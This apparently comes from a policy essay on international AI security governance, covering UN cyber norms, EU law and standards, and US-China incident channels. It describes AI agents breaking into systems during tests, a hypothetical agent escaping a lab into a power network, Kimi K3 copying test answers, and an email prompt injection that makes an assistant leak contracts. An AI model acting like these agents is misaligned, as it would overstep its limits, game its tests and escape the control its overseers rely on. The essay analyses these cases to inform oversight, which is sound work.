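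A conscientious government could build a fairly complete policy from these two norms. But because the norms set no deadline, name no recipient for reports and leave "reasonable" undefined, a reluctant government could publish a web page about responsible disclosure and claim to have met them. That looseness made it easier for states with very different legal systems to endorse the same text. Others have since tried to add the detail. Switzerland, for example, sponsors the Geneva Manual, whose first two chapters explain how companies, researchers and other groups can help carry out the norms on supply chains, vulnerability reporting and critical infrastructure.

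### The July 2026 session

The Global Mechanism held its first substantive session in New York from 20 to 24 July 2026. AI came up throughout the debate on threats, mainly as a tool for attackers. According to the United Nations transcript of 20 July, the EU's representative said attackers were using new AI models to exploit zero-days almost as soon as somebody discovered them. Italy said AI found vulnerabilities and wrote the code to exploit them faster than traditional defences could respond. Türkiye worried that abilities once limited to a few skilled groups would reach criminals and terrorists. Algeria was concerned that a few actors would keep the best AI tools while poorer countries could not defend themselves.

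Fewer of the statements dealt with flaws in AI systems themselves. Mexico listed the security of models, the integrity of their data, the AI supply chain and the ability to respond to incidents. It said these matter because critical infrastructure increasingly depends on AI. In the debate on norms, Switzerland asked for discussion of data poisoning and the manipulation of AI systems. Both countries' concerns fit easily under norms (i) and (j).

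AI agents that break into systems without instructions fit the norms less well. Most of the eleven concern what governments do, support or knowingly permit, and a government may not foresee that a company will lose control of a model during a test. EU Cyber Direct notes that AI introduces forms of autonomy that strain norms written for conduct under human direction. This is a gap in Brazil's argument that rules about actions do not become outdated, because the norms' drafters assumed that a person had decided on the action.

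On the norms themselves the states divided into more than two camps, as the United Nations transcript of 21 July shows.

| Position | Who took it in July | What they proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Apply the existing norms first | The EU, the Pacific Islands Forum, Switzerland, Japan and many others | Finish the checklist, exchange national experience, train officials |
| Add voluntary norms | China and Iran | New norms on subjects such as AI and data security (China) or the accountability of private companies (Iran) |
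| Do both, if all states agree | Brazil | Keep any work on new norms inside the Global Mechanism |
| Negotiate binding rules | Cuba | A broad legal instrument with permanent monitoring |

China's proposal for a new norm on AI's effect on cybersecurity, with safeguards for frontier models, is therefore not a proposal for a treaty. Türkiye also suggested voluntary norms for the responsible development and release of highly capable models, along with shared risk assessments and exchanges of information on AI incidents. Several states that wanted to carry out the existing norms first were open to adding more later. Kiribati, for instance, wanted to leave the question to the review conference, when states would have some experience to draw on.

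Cuba's delegate argued most directly against the voluntary approach, saying that non-binding norms depend on each state's political will and that the yearly rise in cyberattacks proves they are not enough. Cuba also denied that the norms are universally accepted, because most states had no seat in the expert groups that wrote them. The General Assembly's later endorsements weaken that objection. The rise in attacks shows that the norms have not stopped them, but it cannot show whether there would have been more without the norms or fewer under a treaty.

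### The thematic groups and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance

Two Dedicated Thematic Groups will carry out the next stage of the work. They first meet from 7 to 11 December 2026, so they have made no recommendations yet. According to UNODA, one group addresses specific challenges in ICT security and the other is meant to speed up capacity building, which means training, institutions and technical help for states that lack them. Both may consult technical experts and other outsiders, though some states have used their right to block organisations from the talks.

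UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security* describes narrower topics for this round. The group on specific challenges, led by Australia and Egypt, covers emerging threats and technological developments that affect critical infrastructure. The capacity-building group, led by Malaysia and the Netherlands, covers the basic abilities states need to protect that infrastructure and apply the agreed framework. Rupp (2026) had recommended a similar approach in *The UN's New Global Mechanism on Cybersecurity*, with critical infrastructure as the first subject. AI falls within this topic when it threatens a power grid or hospital, or when either depends on it. A leak of private files from an ordinary AI office assistant would probably fall outside it.

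According to the United Nations outline of their work, the groups can hear experts nominated by states, discuss a rotating list of issues and draft recommendations, but they cannot make decisions themselves. The outline also says that the Chair sends out guiding questions beforehand. Brazil warned in July that the groups needed a clear procedure for passing their recommendations to the plenary for adoption. China insisted that states choose the topics by consensus, arguing that letting the Chair pick the most popular ones would amount to a vote. A useful recommendation on reporting flaws in AI models would therefore need a topic that includes it, agreement within the group and the plenary's consent.

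There is also some doubt about whether this is the right forum for AI. UNIDIR reports that in July the Global Mechanism was asked to avoid duplicating other UN talks, such as those on the impact and governance of AI. Türkiye attached the same condition to its own proposals. But the EU lists the cybersecurity implications of AI among its priorities for practical work, according to *EU promotes global cooperation on cybersecurity at first UN Global Mechanism session* (2026), by its diplomatic service, the EEAS. The UN transcript of 24 July shows that Thailand asked at the closing meeting for the capacity-building group to take up AI and security early.

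The main parallel forum is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The General Assembly created it in August 2025 through resolution 79/325, and it first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, two weeks before the New York session. According to the invitation circulated by ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, the meeting was for governments, civil society and the private sector, and its co-chairs were the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. The resolution limits the forum to non-military AI and includes safe, secure and trustworthy systems among the Dialogue's themes.

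Each forum covers part of the security of AI systems. The Global Mechanism has the norms on supply chains and vulnerability reporting, the directory of contacts, and diplomats who know cybersecurity, but its mandate concerns the conduct of states and international security. The Dialogue can discuss how companies should build and test models, but it has no agreed norms on vulnerabilities. If delegates to each forum leave AI security to the other, neither forum may take up issues such as the disclosure of flaws in models.

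Egriselda López, El Salvador's ambassador, is in a position to prevent this because she chairs the Global Mechanism for its first two years and co-chairs the Dialogue. EU Cyber Direct sees an unusual opportunity in this overlap but warns that, without deliberate planning, the two sets of talks will run side by side. One modest option would be for the Dialogue to collect technical advice on reporting AI flaws and for the Global Mechanism to add it to the guidance on norm (j). That would avoid duplication and need no new norm, although the Global Mechanism would still have to agree on the text.

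### Whether states do what they have endorsed

The most serious objection to relying on the norms is that governments endorse them without changing their behavior. In July, Ukraine said Russian cyberattacks had hit its energy sector, telecommunications, transport and public administration, all of which the norm on critical infrastructure should protect. Russia rejected the accusation and called Ukraine the most brazen violator of the framework. Israel, which opposes both new norms and a treaty, accepted that some states were disregarding the 2015 norms.

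The evidence that states apply the norms comes almost entirely from the states themselves. The EU's paper lists the laws, agencies and networks that correspond to each of the eleven norms. Canada has published a survey of its own measures. For the supply-chain norm, Italy cites its national evaluation and certification centre and its trusted procurement rules. Albania says its certification scheme serves the same norm and its coordinated disclosure policy carries out the reporting norm. The Netherlands has helped other countries draw up disclosure policies.

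These reports show that some governments have relevant laws, but they are weak evidence that the norms led to those laws. EU members would have had to adopt the EU's cybersecurity directive regardless of the norms, and Albania, a candidate for membership, has been copying EU law. A government can compile its report by matching its existing measures to the nearest norms. No independent body checks whether the measures work, and the states that report are likely to be those with the most measures to report.

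Other cases suggest that the norms influenced policy more directly. The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) endorsed them in principle and turned them into a checklist for its members. Thailand says it built the norms into its cybersecurity plan for 2022 to 2027 and is using the ASEAN checklist and the UN draft to write the next one. Brazil says the norms guided its national policies on critical infrastructure. The African Union is preparing its own guidelines. In these cases officials started from the UN text, or say they did, and we can hardly expect clearer evidence that a voluntary norm had influence.

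Defenders of the norms also point out that governments cite them when publicly accusing other states. In July 2026 the EU and the United Kingdom condemned Russia for using companies, activists and criminals to carry out cyberattacks, and the EU imposed sanctions on people and organisations involved. The EU's delegate told the UN that using such proxies went against the norms on how a state's territory may be used and on critical infrastructure. Russia had endorsed the same norms, so it could not dismiss them as European standards. It denied the facts and accused Ukraine under the same framework. The norms give governments a shared standard for criticism, but no one has the authority to decide which accusations are true.

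A treaty would not automatically supply such an authority, and legal force does not guarantee obedience. In response to those who think states would take binding norms more seriously, Ukraine's delegate observed that the UN Charter is binding and Russia breaches it anyway. Most states might still behave better under binding rules than under voluntary ones, and the reporting of software flaws depends on their everyday conduct.

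Public criticism also works much better for some norms than for others. An attack on a power station is visible, and a government that condemns it can cite a norm against exactly that act. A state's failure to "encourage" the reporting of vulnerabilities gives critics no comparable event to point to. When the EU's delegate described how Russian security services paid private companies for vulnerability research, the delegate again cited the norms on territory and critical infrastructure, not norm (j). Outsiders could criticise a state under norm (j) more easily if the state had first described what it does about vulnerabilities. The Netherlands has proposed a voluntary system of self-reporting based on the checklist. A question in it about whether national disclosure policies cover AI models would give other governments a specific answer to compare with each state's practice.

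## The case for national laws and shared technical standards

A government can make security a condition of selling AI products in its own market without first persuading other governments to do the same. Foreign companies that want customers there then have to comply. Supporters of this approach expect security to spread through trade, without a treaty. Henna Virkkunen, the European Union's technology chief, told Reuters in October 2026 that the EU's AI Act was enough to address the risks from rogue AI systems.

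### How one market's rule spreads

The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this process the Brussels effect. It depends on a market too large for companies to give up and a rule that applies to the product wherever its maker is based. It works best when making separate versions for different countries costs more than following the strictest rule everywhere. This is often true of software, because companies usually prefer to maintain one version of a program.

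In the earlier example, a safeguard would cost a country's AI companies $10 million a year, and their own government had no reason to require it. Suppose the EU requires it and those companies earn $30 million a year there. They will install it even without a requirement at home, and customers in other countries will benefit too if the companies sell the same version everywhere. If the companies earned only $6 million a year in the EU, they would do better to leave that market.

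Shared technical standards make compliance cheaper. If an annual audit costs €200,000, a company selling in five countries that each require their own pays €1 million a year. If all five accept an audit against the same standard, it pays €200,000. The EU already works this way internally. Article 4 of its Cyber Resilience Act bars member states from keeping out a product on cybersecurity grounds if it complies with the Act. Between countries outside such a union, a common standard is not enough, because each authority also has to trust the other's auditors. That usually takes an agreement between governments, though a much narrower one than a treaty on AI security.

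### The security duties in the AI Act

Article 15 of the AI Act covers high-risk systems, such as those for hiring staff or deciding on credit. Providers must make these systems resilient against outsiders who try to change the systems' behaviour. The article mentions data poisoning, manipulated inputs and attacks on confidentiality, among other attacks. A recruitment chatbot that obeys an instruction hidden in a CV would clearly fail this requirement. Article 73 also requires providers to report serious incidents, normally within 15 days.

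However, the EU has postponed the high-risk requirements until 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and until August 2028 for AI built into products already covered by their own safety laws.

Article 55 covers general-purpose models above the Act's computation threshold for systemic risk. Providers must test these models against attack, protect them and the physical infrastructure they run on, and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and the Commission has had the power to fine providers since August 2026. A company that breaches Article 15 or 55 can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

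### The Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act covers almost all hardware and software sold in the EU that connects to a device or network, whether or not it contains AI. Most of it applies from 11 December 2027, when manufacturers will have to ensure their products have no known exploitable vulnerabilities when sold, provide free security updates and run a policy for coordinated disclosure. They must also keep a list of the components in each product. Such lists would have helped the organisations that spent weeks looking for Log4j. However, manufacturers need only list the top-level components, and a library like Log4j is often several layers below those.

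The reporting duties in Article 14 began earlier, on 11 September 2026, and they also cover products already on the market. A manufacturer must report any vulnerability in its product if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited it. It must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of this, a fuller notice within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a corrective or mitigating measure becoming available. For severe security incidents, the first two deadlines are the same, and the final report is due a month after the fuller notice. Organisations that support open-source software must also report, to the extent that they take part in its development, according to the *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026) from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

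According to *Penalties*, an online guide to the Act, the maximum fine is €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €250 million.

Whether the Act covers an AI service depends on how the company delivers it. *The Cyber Resilience Act*, an unofficial copy of the law on cyberresilienceact.eu, defines a product to include remote data processing that it needs to perform one of its functions, provided the manufacturer designed that processing or is responsible for its design. An app that sends questions to its maker's own model therefore seems to be covered along with the model. Coverage is less clear for an app that rents a model from another company, or for a chatbot that people use only through a web browser.

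The law firm Lewis Silkin called the Act a global benchmark for digital security, but it is too early to know whether that is true. ENISA's reporting platform opened on schedule in September and, according to cyberresilienceact.eu, accepts only compulsory reports for now. The Commission has until September 2028 to assess how well the platform works.

### What the standards ask of AI developers

Laws like these tend to require an "appropriate" level of security and leave standards to define what that means in practice. The most specific standard for AI is ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025). Its 13 principles cover an AI system from design to disposal and distinguish requirements ("shall") from recommendations ("should").

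Several of the "shall" provisions correspond to weaknesses described earlier.

- Against prompt injection, an AI system gets only the permissions on other systems that it needs to function.
- Against poisoning, developers record where their public training data came from. They also publish cryptographic hashes, a kind of digital fingerprint, so that others can check that nobody has altered the model's components.
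- Against theft, developers protect confidential model weights in proportion to the risk.
- For flaws found later, developers and the organisations that run the system publish a disclosure policy and keep a tested plan for incidents.

ETSI also covers flaws that nobody can repair. Developers provide patches "where possible", and if they cannot resolve a threat, they must tell the organisations that run the system, which must then tell their users. These requirements go further than the UN norm on vulnerability reporting.

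The provisions on checking are weaker. Organisations "should" use independent security testers and "should" analyse their logs for unexpected behaviour. A company could therefore meet the standard even if it tested its own system and never analysed its logs.

The standard builds on the *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development* and on a British code of practice, according to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*. The British and American cyber agencies published the guidelines in 2023 with partners from 16 other countries, though not China. They are advice to developers on secure design, development, deployment and operation, and include the principle that companies should take responsibility for their customers' security. A shared standard can develop this way without a treaty. Agencies agree on advice, a standards body turns it into requirements,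 and a law or a customer's contract can then make those requirements compulsory.

Companies are not obliged to follow ETSI's text, although national standards bodies in Europe had to adopt it by 30 September 2026 and withdraw any conflicting standards. Under EU law, a product that meets a "harmonised" standard is presumed to comply with the law, but ETSI's text is not a harmonised standard. Two other bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are drafting the harmonised standards for the AI Act. SecurityWorldMarket's *ETSI releases global EN standard for securing AI* calls ETSI's document globally applicable, which is true in the sense that anyone may use it.

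### The United States and China

Lee and Hedlin write in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that no US federal law specifically requires AI companies to report security incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government. Two bills that would change this, the AI Incident Reporting Act and the FRONTIER Act, have stalled in Congress.

Some US states have passed their own reporting laws. California requires developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP to report critical safety incidents to its Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report. Both laws are mainly about catastrophic harm, so they would not cover most of the flaws that Europe's reporting rules are meant to catch.

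At the federal level, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. They promised to identify and correct safety problems, with internal controls and outside auditors. Lee and Hedlin point out that the accord does not require the companies to notify a regulator and sets no deadlines for reporting. The administration's Super Intelligence Force is working on ways for companies to report intrusions and other incidents, but it is not a regulator, and someone else would have to make its recommendations binding.

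The government also has limited means to check what companies tell it. The Commerce Department's AI testing centre has a budget of $15 million a year, while its British counterpart has almost $90 million. Yet American developers released 59 notable models in 2025, and British developers released one.

China regulates more directly. Since 2023, it has required providers of public generative AI services that could influence public opinion to carry out a security assessment and file details of their algorithms. The Cyberspace Administration of China has more recently demanded security testing, ways to trace models, and protection against system vulnerabilities and loss of control. The administration and the state planning agency have also sent officials to AI laboratories to discuss restricting the release of the most advanced models.

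Lee and Hedlin doubt that China has the expertise to match this authority. Several ministries and agencies share the oversight, some lack technical staff, and many of the best specialists work at private institutes that cannot demand access to a company's models. China can order companies to do almost anything, but it may struggle to judge the results. The United States has the opposite problem, since it has a specialised testing centre but companies have no federal duty to report to it.

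### One exploited flaw, and whom the company must tell

Suppose a company in Boston sells an AI email assistant as an app. The company has customers in several EU countries but no office in the EU, only an authorised representative in Dublin. At 9 a.m. on a Monday, a German customer sends it logs showing that an attacker hid instructions in an email that made the assistant forward confidential contracts.

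The 24 hours start when the company learns of the exploitation from any source. Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* explains that a customer's complaint or a media report also starts the clock. Because the company has no main establishment in the EU, under Article 14 it must report to the computer security incident response team (CSIRT) of the country where its representative is based. If it had no representative, it would report in the country of its main importer or, failing that, its main distributor. If it had none of these, it would report in the country with the most users.

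| Who must be told | Deadline | When the duty applies |
|---|---|---|
| Ireland's CSIRT and ENISA, through one platform | Early warning by 9 a.m. on Tuesday; fuller notice by 9 a.m. on Thursday; final report within 14 days of a fix or mitigation | In this case, because someone has exploited the flaw |
| Affected users | In a timely manner, with no fixed number of hours | In this case |
| A data protection authority in the EU | Generally 72 hours | If personal data leaked; the duty falls on whoever controls the data, often the customer |
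| The Commission's AI Office | Without undue delay | If the company also provides a model with systemic risk and the incident is serious |
| US federal government | None | No duty specific to AI |
| California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency | Only for developers of the largest models and for critical safety incidents, which a leak of contracts would hardly be |
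| China's industry ministry | Two days | Only if the company also sells the product in China |

The company may never eliminate this flaw, because it is a form of prompt injection. The European rules allow for that by starting the 14-day period for the final report when the company releases any measure that corrects or mitigates the flaw. If the company releases a change ten days after the complaint to stop the assistant from forwarding attachments without the user's approval, its final report is due 24 days after the complaint.

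The Irish team passes the notice on to its counterparts in the other EU countries where the company sells the app, although it can delay this on security grounds. It has no duty to warn Brazil or the United States. A Brazilian customer would probably still receive the safer version of the app, because the company has little reason to maintain two versions. The fix therefore reaches other countries more easily than the warning does, and a Brazilian hospital that had already lost files might not find out why.

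### What market rules do not reach

The AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and the Cyber Resilience Act exempts products developed exclusively for national security or defence. A commercial model that an army also uses is still covered when it is sold to the public. But Csernatoni and Pawlak (2026), in *When AI Agents Attack*, a paper for the research institute Carnegie Europe, point out that some of the most consequential autonomous cyber capabilities may emerge in the area the AI Act excludes.

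Open-weight models weaken the mechanism in a different way. A regulator can fine a company for selling an insecure model in Europe or order the company to withdraw it. But if a developer with no European business publishes the weights online, the regulator has no sales to threaten, and nobody can recall the copies. A European company that builds a product on such a model still has to secure that product, but criminals can use the same model without needing access to the market.

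Agents are the hardest case for Virkkunen's claim. Csernatoni and Pawlak argue that the AI Act has no separate category for agents and that EU rules apply mainly when a product enters the market. An agent's behaviour varies with its tools and surroundings, so it can pass an assessment and act less safely a month later. Csernatoni and Pawlak also think the EU relies too much on developers and requires too little of the organisations that give agents access to their files and accounts. They want continuous monitoring, limits on what agents may do, and ways to suspend an agent whose behaviour changes.

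This criticism is a little too broad. The Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to report and fix flaws long after the sale, and under ETSI's standard, organisations that run AI systems should log what those systems do. But the standard is voluntary, and the Act's reporting duty concerns flaws in a manufacturer's own product. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the weaknesses they exploited were largely in other people's systems, so the Act probably would not have required OpenAI to report them.

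The AI Act has a similar gap. Article 2 exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. The break-ins of 2026 happened during tests. Where the model was unreleased, a company could argue that the exemption applied. The Commission could answer that a test reaching real companies' servers takes place in real-world conditions. Virkkunen's confidence seems premature until a court or an amendment settles this.

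Some specialists think the laws' basic design will not suit agents. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) concludes that high-risk agents cannot currently meet the AI Act's requirements if their behaviour changes in ways that nobody can trace. If that is right, the Act would keep such agents out of high-risk uses, which may be the safest result but will disappoint companies that hoped to certify them. The Cyber Resilience Act asks manufacturers to run a sound process for handling vulnerabilities but does not demand products free of them. Mayoral-Vilches (2026) argues in *Certifying Ghosts* that AI agents undermine the assumptions that make this approach reasonable.

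Lastly, national rules overlap and sometimes conflict. Mishcon de Reya's *Agentic AI and cybersecurity* (2026) explains that a single AI agent can fall under the AI Act, the Cyber Resilience Act, data protection law and two further EU laws on network security and financial services. A large company can pay lawyers to sort this out, but a small one may decide not to sell in Europe.

Conflicts between countries are harder to resolve, because a company cannot satisfy both governments by following the stricter rule. In mid-2026 a US export-control directive required Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Csernatoni and Pawlak, this effectively disabled the models for all customers. European businesses that had built products on them could have followed every EU rule and still suddenly lost access.

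## The case for small agreements between a few states

Rival governments can agree to warn each other long before they agree on rules, because sending warnings does not require either to change how it builds or uses AI. Allies can also share information they would never give every UN member, such as how a dangerous model performed in tests. Supporters of small agreements want to start with what small groups can do now, and many doubt that a treaty is close. Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

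### How the United States and China came to agree on a channel

In May 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing and agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI. On 20 September, shortly before Xi's visit to Washington, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese officials in Manhattan and proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents. Bessent called it a "notification mechanism" for incidents that could affect national security (SecurityWeek, *US Proposes AI Incident Alert System in Talks With China, Bessent Says*, 2026). The proposal did not cover chip export controls, and Beijing did not immediately say whether it accepted (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026).

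On 24 September China's Commerce Ministry announced that China and the United States had held their first dialogue on AI as part of their regular trade consultations, according to Yicai's *商务部：在中美经贸磋商机制下 双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* (2026). Including AI in the trade consultations gives the talks senior officials and regular meetings, but a trade dispute could interrupt them. That risk grew in late November, when the United States announced plans for a 20% tariff on China. The current trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026).

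The US and Chinese governments published the results of the Washington summit on 25 and 26 September. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two texts, which are almost the same. Each announces a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

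In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he wanted the dialogue to prevent "a misunderstanding between our two systems" and expected the two sides to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi were due to work out the details of the channel in Shenzhen the following week, according to Khaleej Times' *Trump, Xi to discuss AI safety* (2026).

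They met there on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, but the report of the meeting in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times (2026) did not mention the channel. The next day Trump told reporters that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails". He did not explain what these would be or when negotiations would start, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

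On military AI, Bessent also said the two leaders had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement released after the talks contains this agreement. It would go further than Xi's 2024 agreement with President Biden, which concerned only the decision to use nuclear weapons.

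Nothing public by late November showed that the leaders had settled how the channel would work. *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026), on the Taiwanese news site UDN, gave 27 November as the date of the next AI dialogue. On 24 November, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri argued in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) that the two governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system.

### What both governments have confirmed

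The agreement is narrower than American officials have suggested. The table separates the points both governments have confirmed from those only one has reported.

| Point | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| A channel for AI incidents | Yes, in writing | Yes, in writing |
| A dialogue on risks and benefits | Yes, in writing | Yes, in writing |
| Date of the next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
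| Calling the technology "super intelligence" | The leaders agreed to do so | The September text uses "AI" |
| Exchanging methods for testing models before release | Bessent expects it | Not in the September text or Global Times' report on Shenzhen |
| Human control | No major military action without a human | AI in general must stay under human control |
| "Joint guardrails" | Trump announced them | Not in Global Times' report on Shenzhen |

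The two accounts are compatible on human control but do not amount to the same promise. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* reports that China's foreign ministry did not mention any limits on military systems. The two governments would also need to decide which operations count as major, and whether a commander must approve each strike or only the operation as a whole.

### What the public does not know about the channel

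Neither government has published a definition of an incident. The September texts refer simply to incidents, while Bessent spoke in November of serious ones and had earlier proposed a system for those that could affect national security. Kimi K3 copied test answers from GitHub, which was an incident in the ordinary sense but hardly threatened American security. A low threshold would produce many trivial alerts, while a high one might leave the line unused until a crisis. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times, asks whether a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash would count.

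It is also unclear who would answer. Bessent and China's Vice-Premier He Lifeng lead the dialogue, but economic officials cannot tell from a power company's logs whether an intruder is a runaway agent or a spy. It is not obvious which of China's AI oversight bodies would take the call. The American government may have nothing to report, because no federal law requires AI companies to tell it about incidents. Lee and Hedlin therefore want both countries to use the November dialogue to discuss which domestic reforms would make the channel work. A Chinese company might also keep an incident quiet. Chan told AFP that Chinese laboratories are "scared of revealing things that might hurt their reputation".

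Public statements also do not explain what each side must do after an alert, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes. It is unclear whether the recipient must reply within an hour, or at all, and whether the sender must shut the agent down, hand over its logs or answer further questions. Infocom adds that the White House gave no date for the channel to start working.

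### An agent enters the other country's power network by accident

Accidents across borders have already happened. OpenAI has acknowledged that its agents hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. In October 2026, researchers detected a group of agents linked to the Chinese technology company Tencent that were seeking information from a map app. Tencent's AI division said that it had found no deliberate targeting and that the activity came from tests of other companies' models, according to Khaleej Times.

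Australia is an American ally, so nobody was likely to mistake the intrusion for an act of war. The same accident between the United States and China would be more dangerous. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, cited in The Straits Times, writes that it is unclear how either government would assure the other that it had not ordered an attack. If an AI system interfered with a nuclear command network, officials might have only minutes to decide, according to the newspaper's *AI rivalry hangs over Trump-Xi talks*.

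Suppose an American laboratory is testing an agent that escapes and enters the network of a power company in Guangdong. The company's staff see an intruder using a stolen password from a server in Virginia. A message from Washington that reads "this was an accident" would tell them very little, because a government that had ordered the attack would send the same message. To be believed, the first message would need information that the company can check and that an attacker would not want to give away:

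- the internet addresses the agent used and the exact times of its connections, so that the company can compare them with its own logs;
- every account, password and machine the agent is known to have reached, including any that the company has not yet found;
- anything the agent left behind, such as files or new accounts, and how to remove it;
- the time at which the laboratory stopped the agent, after which the traffic should cease;
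- what the laboratory does not yet know, and the name of an engineer who can answer questions.

An example with invented numbers shows why the details matter. Suppose Chinese analysts initially think an accident and an attack are equally likely. They expect the American government to send a bare assurance in 90% of accidents and 80% of attacks, so receiving one should raise their estimate of the chance of an accident only slightly, from 50% to about 53%. They expect a full list of the agent's access in 60% of accidents, since laboratories are often slow to work it out. They expect one in only 5% of attacks, because an attacker who sends the list loses that access. Receiving a full list should therefore raise their estimate from 50% to about 92%.

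The list is convincing only if it is complete, and the power company cannot know that at first. An attacker could reveal three ways into the network and hide a fourth. The company would have to keep searching, and its government would be wise to treat the message as provisional until the search was over. An honest sender also takes a risk, because the list may show foreign engineers how a leading American agent works.

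As the Tencent case shows, the company that runs an agent may not be the one that built the model. The operator has the logs, so its government is usually the better one to send the warning, and a rule that gave this duty to the developer's government would often assign it to the wrong state.

### The cyber agreement of 2015

The nearest precedent is the agreement that Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced in September 2015. Each promised that his government would not conduct or knowingly support the theft of trade secrets by computer to benefit its own companies. They also agreed to answer each other's requests for help with investigations and to set up a ministerial dialogue on cybercrime with a hotline. The agreement was a political commitment, not a treaty, and it did not cover ordinary spying on governments.

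FireEye, an American security company, reviewed 72 groups that it suspected of working from China or for Chinese interests. *Red Line Drawn* (2016), its report, found that they were breaking into far fewer networks, but that the decline had begun in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement. FireEye pointed to several other causes, including a reorganisation of China's armed forces and American pressure. The United States had indicted five Chinese officers in May 2014 and was considering sanctions in the weeks before the summit.

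The improvement was also incomplete and did not last. CrowdStrike, another American security company, reported in October 2015 that hackers it linked to the Chinese government had tried to break into the systems of seven American technology and pharmaceutical companies since the announcement. By late 2018 a senior official of the US National Security Agency had accused China of going well beyond the limits of the agreement. The regular dialogue had lapsed by then, and a trade war had begun.

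The agreement probably helped for two or three years, mostly by confirming a change that was already under way. This modestly supports the AI channel, though the comparison is imperfect. The 2015 text prohibited a particular kind of conduct, so each government could accuse the other of breaking it, while the published AI texts prohibit nothing. But to keep the 2015 pledge, China had to give up something valuable, whereas a warning about an accident benefits both governments.

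The pledge also spread. China made a similar promise to the United Kingdom in October 2015, and the G20 leaders endorsed the principle the following month. An agreement between the right two states can therefore lead to a wider norm.

### What allies and middle powers can share

Among the G7 governments, the most ambitious idea is the technology stability board that Canada's AI minister has suggested. Its name recalls the Financial Stability Board, which the G20 set up in 2009 after the banking crisis. Members of that board agree on standards, apply them through their own laws and review one another's progress, but the board has no treaty behind it and cannot fine anyone. A technology board could copy this method for AI security, starting with a shared record of incidents. But China, the main source of open-weight models, belongs to the financial board and not to the G7, so a board limited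 to the G7 would exclude it. The technology board would also need US support, and Trump has said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation", VOA reported.

National testing institutes already cooperate. In November 2024 ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, Singapore, Kenya and the EU, launched a network of AI safety institutes. Its members have run joint tests to check whether they get the same results from the same model. A 2025 exercise tested AI agents, and the British institute led the part on cybersecurity. This work matters for any later agreement because governments cannot apply a common limit if their laboratories measure danger differently. However, the network cannot make a company hand over a model, and China is not a member.

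The exchange of testing practice that Bessent expects would give the two rivals a limited version of the same thing. They might begin by sharing categories instead of secret test results. Lee and Hedlin suggest using a framework linked to the Chinese developer Z.ai and the group Concordia as a template. It puts a model in the green zone if full publication is safe, in the yellow zone if it calls for a staged release or restricted access, and in the red zone if publication must wait for a review. If both countries used these categories, a warning that a "red" model had escaped would need less explanation.

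Middle powers, which have considerable resources but less influence than the United States or China, have their own reasons to cooperate. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) argues that leaps in AI models have made these states anxious about their cybersecurity, and that earlier cyber crises show they are stronger together. For example, they could pool their records of attacks. Three similar break-ins in one country may look like coincidence, but if the pooled records showed fifteen across five countries, that would suggest a single tool or flaw. They could also negotiate together for early access to the models that find vulnerabilities, which American companies and officials now largely control.

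States that are not allies can also make small agreements. China and the Netherlands, a NATO member, issued a joint statement in Beijing supporting international rules on military AI and a role for the UN, according to Elbalad's *الصين وهولندا تتفقان على تعزيز التعاون الدولي لتنظيم الاستخدام العسكري للذكاء الاصطناعي*. They also agreed to stay in contact about export controls, but the statement itself sets no rules.

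### Whether a channel does any good

Critics can fairly point out that a channel does not fix the underlying problems. In the Guangdong case, the laboratory's test environment is still weak after the call, and the power company still has to change its passwords. Supporters can accept this because they want the channel to prevent a wrong reaction to an accident. The kind of message described above would also speed up the repair by showing the company where to look. But it would not help prevent the next accident unless the sender's government made the laboratory improve its tests.

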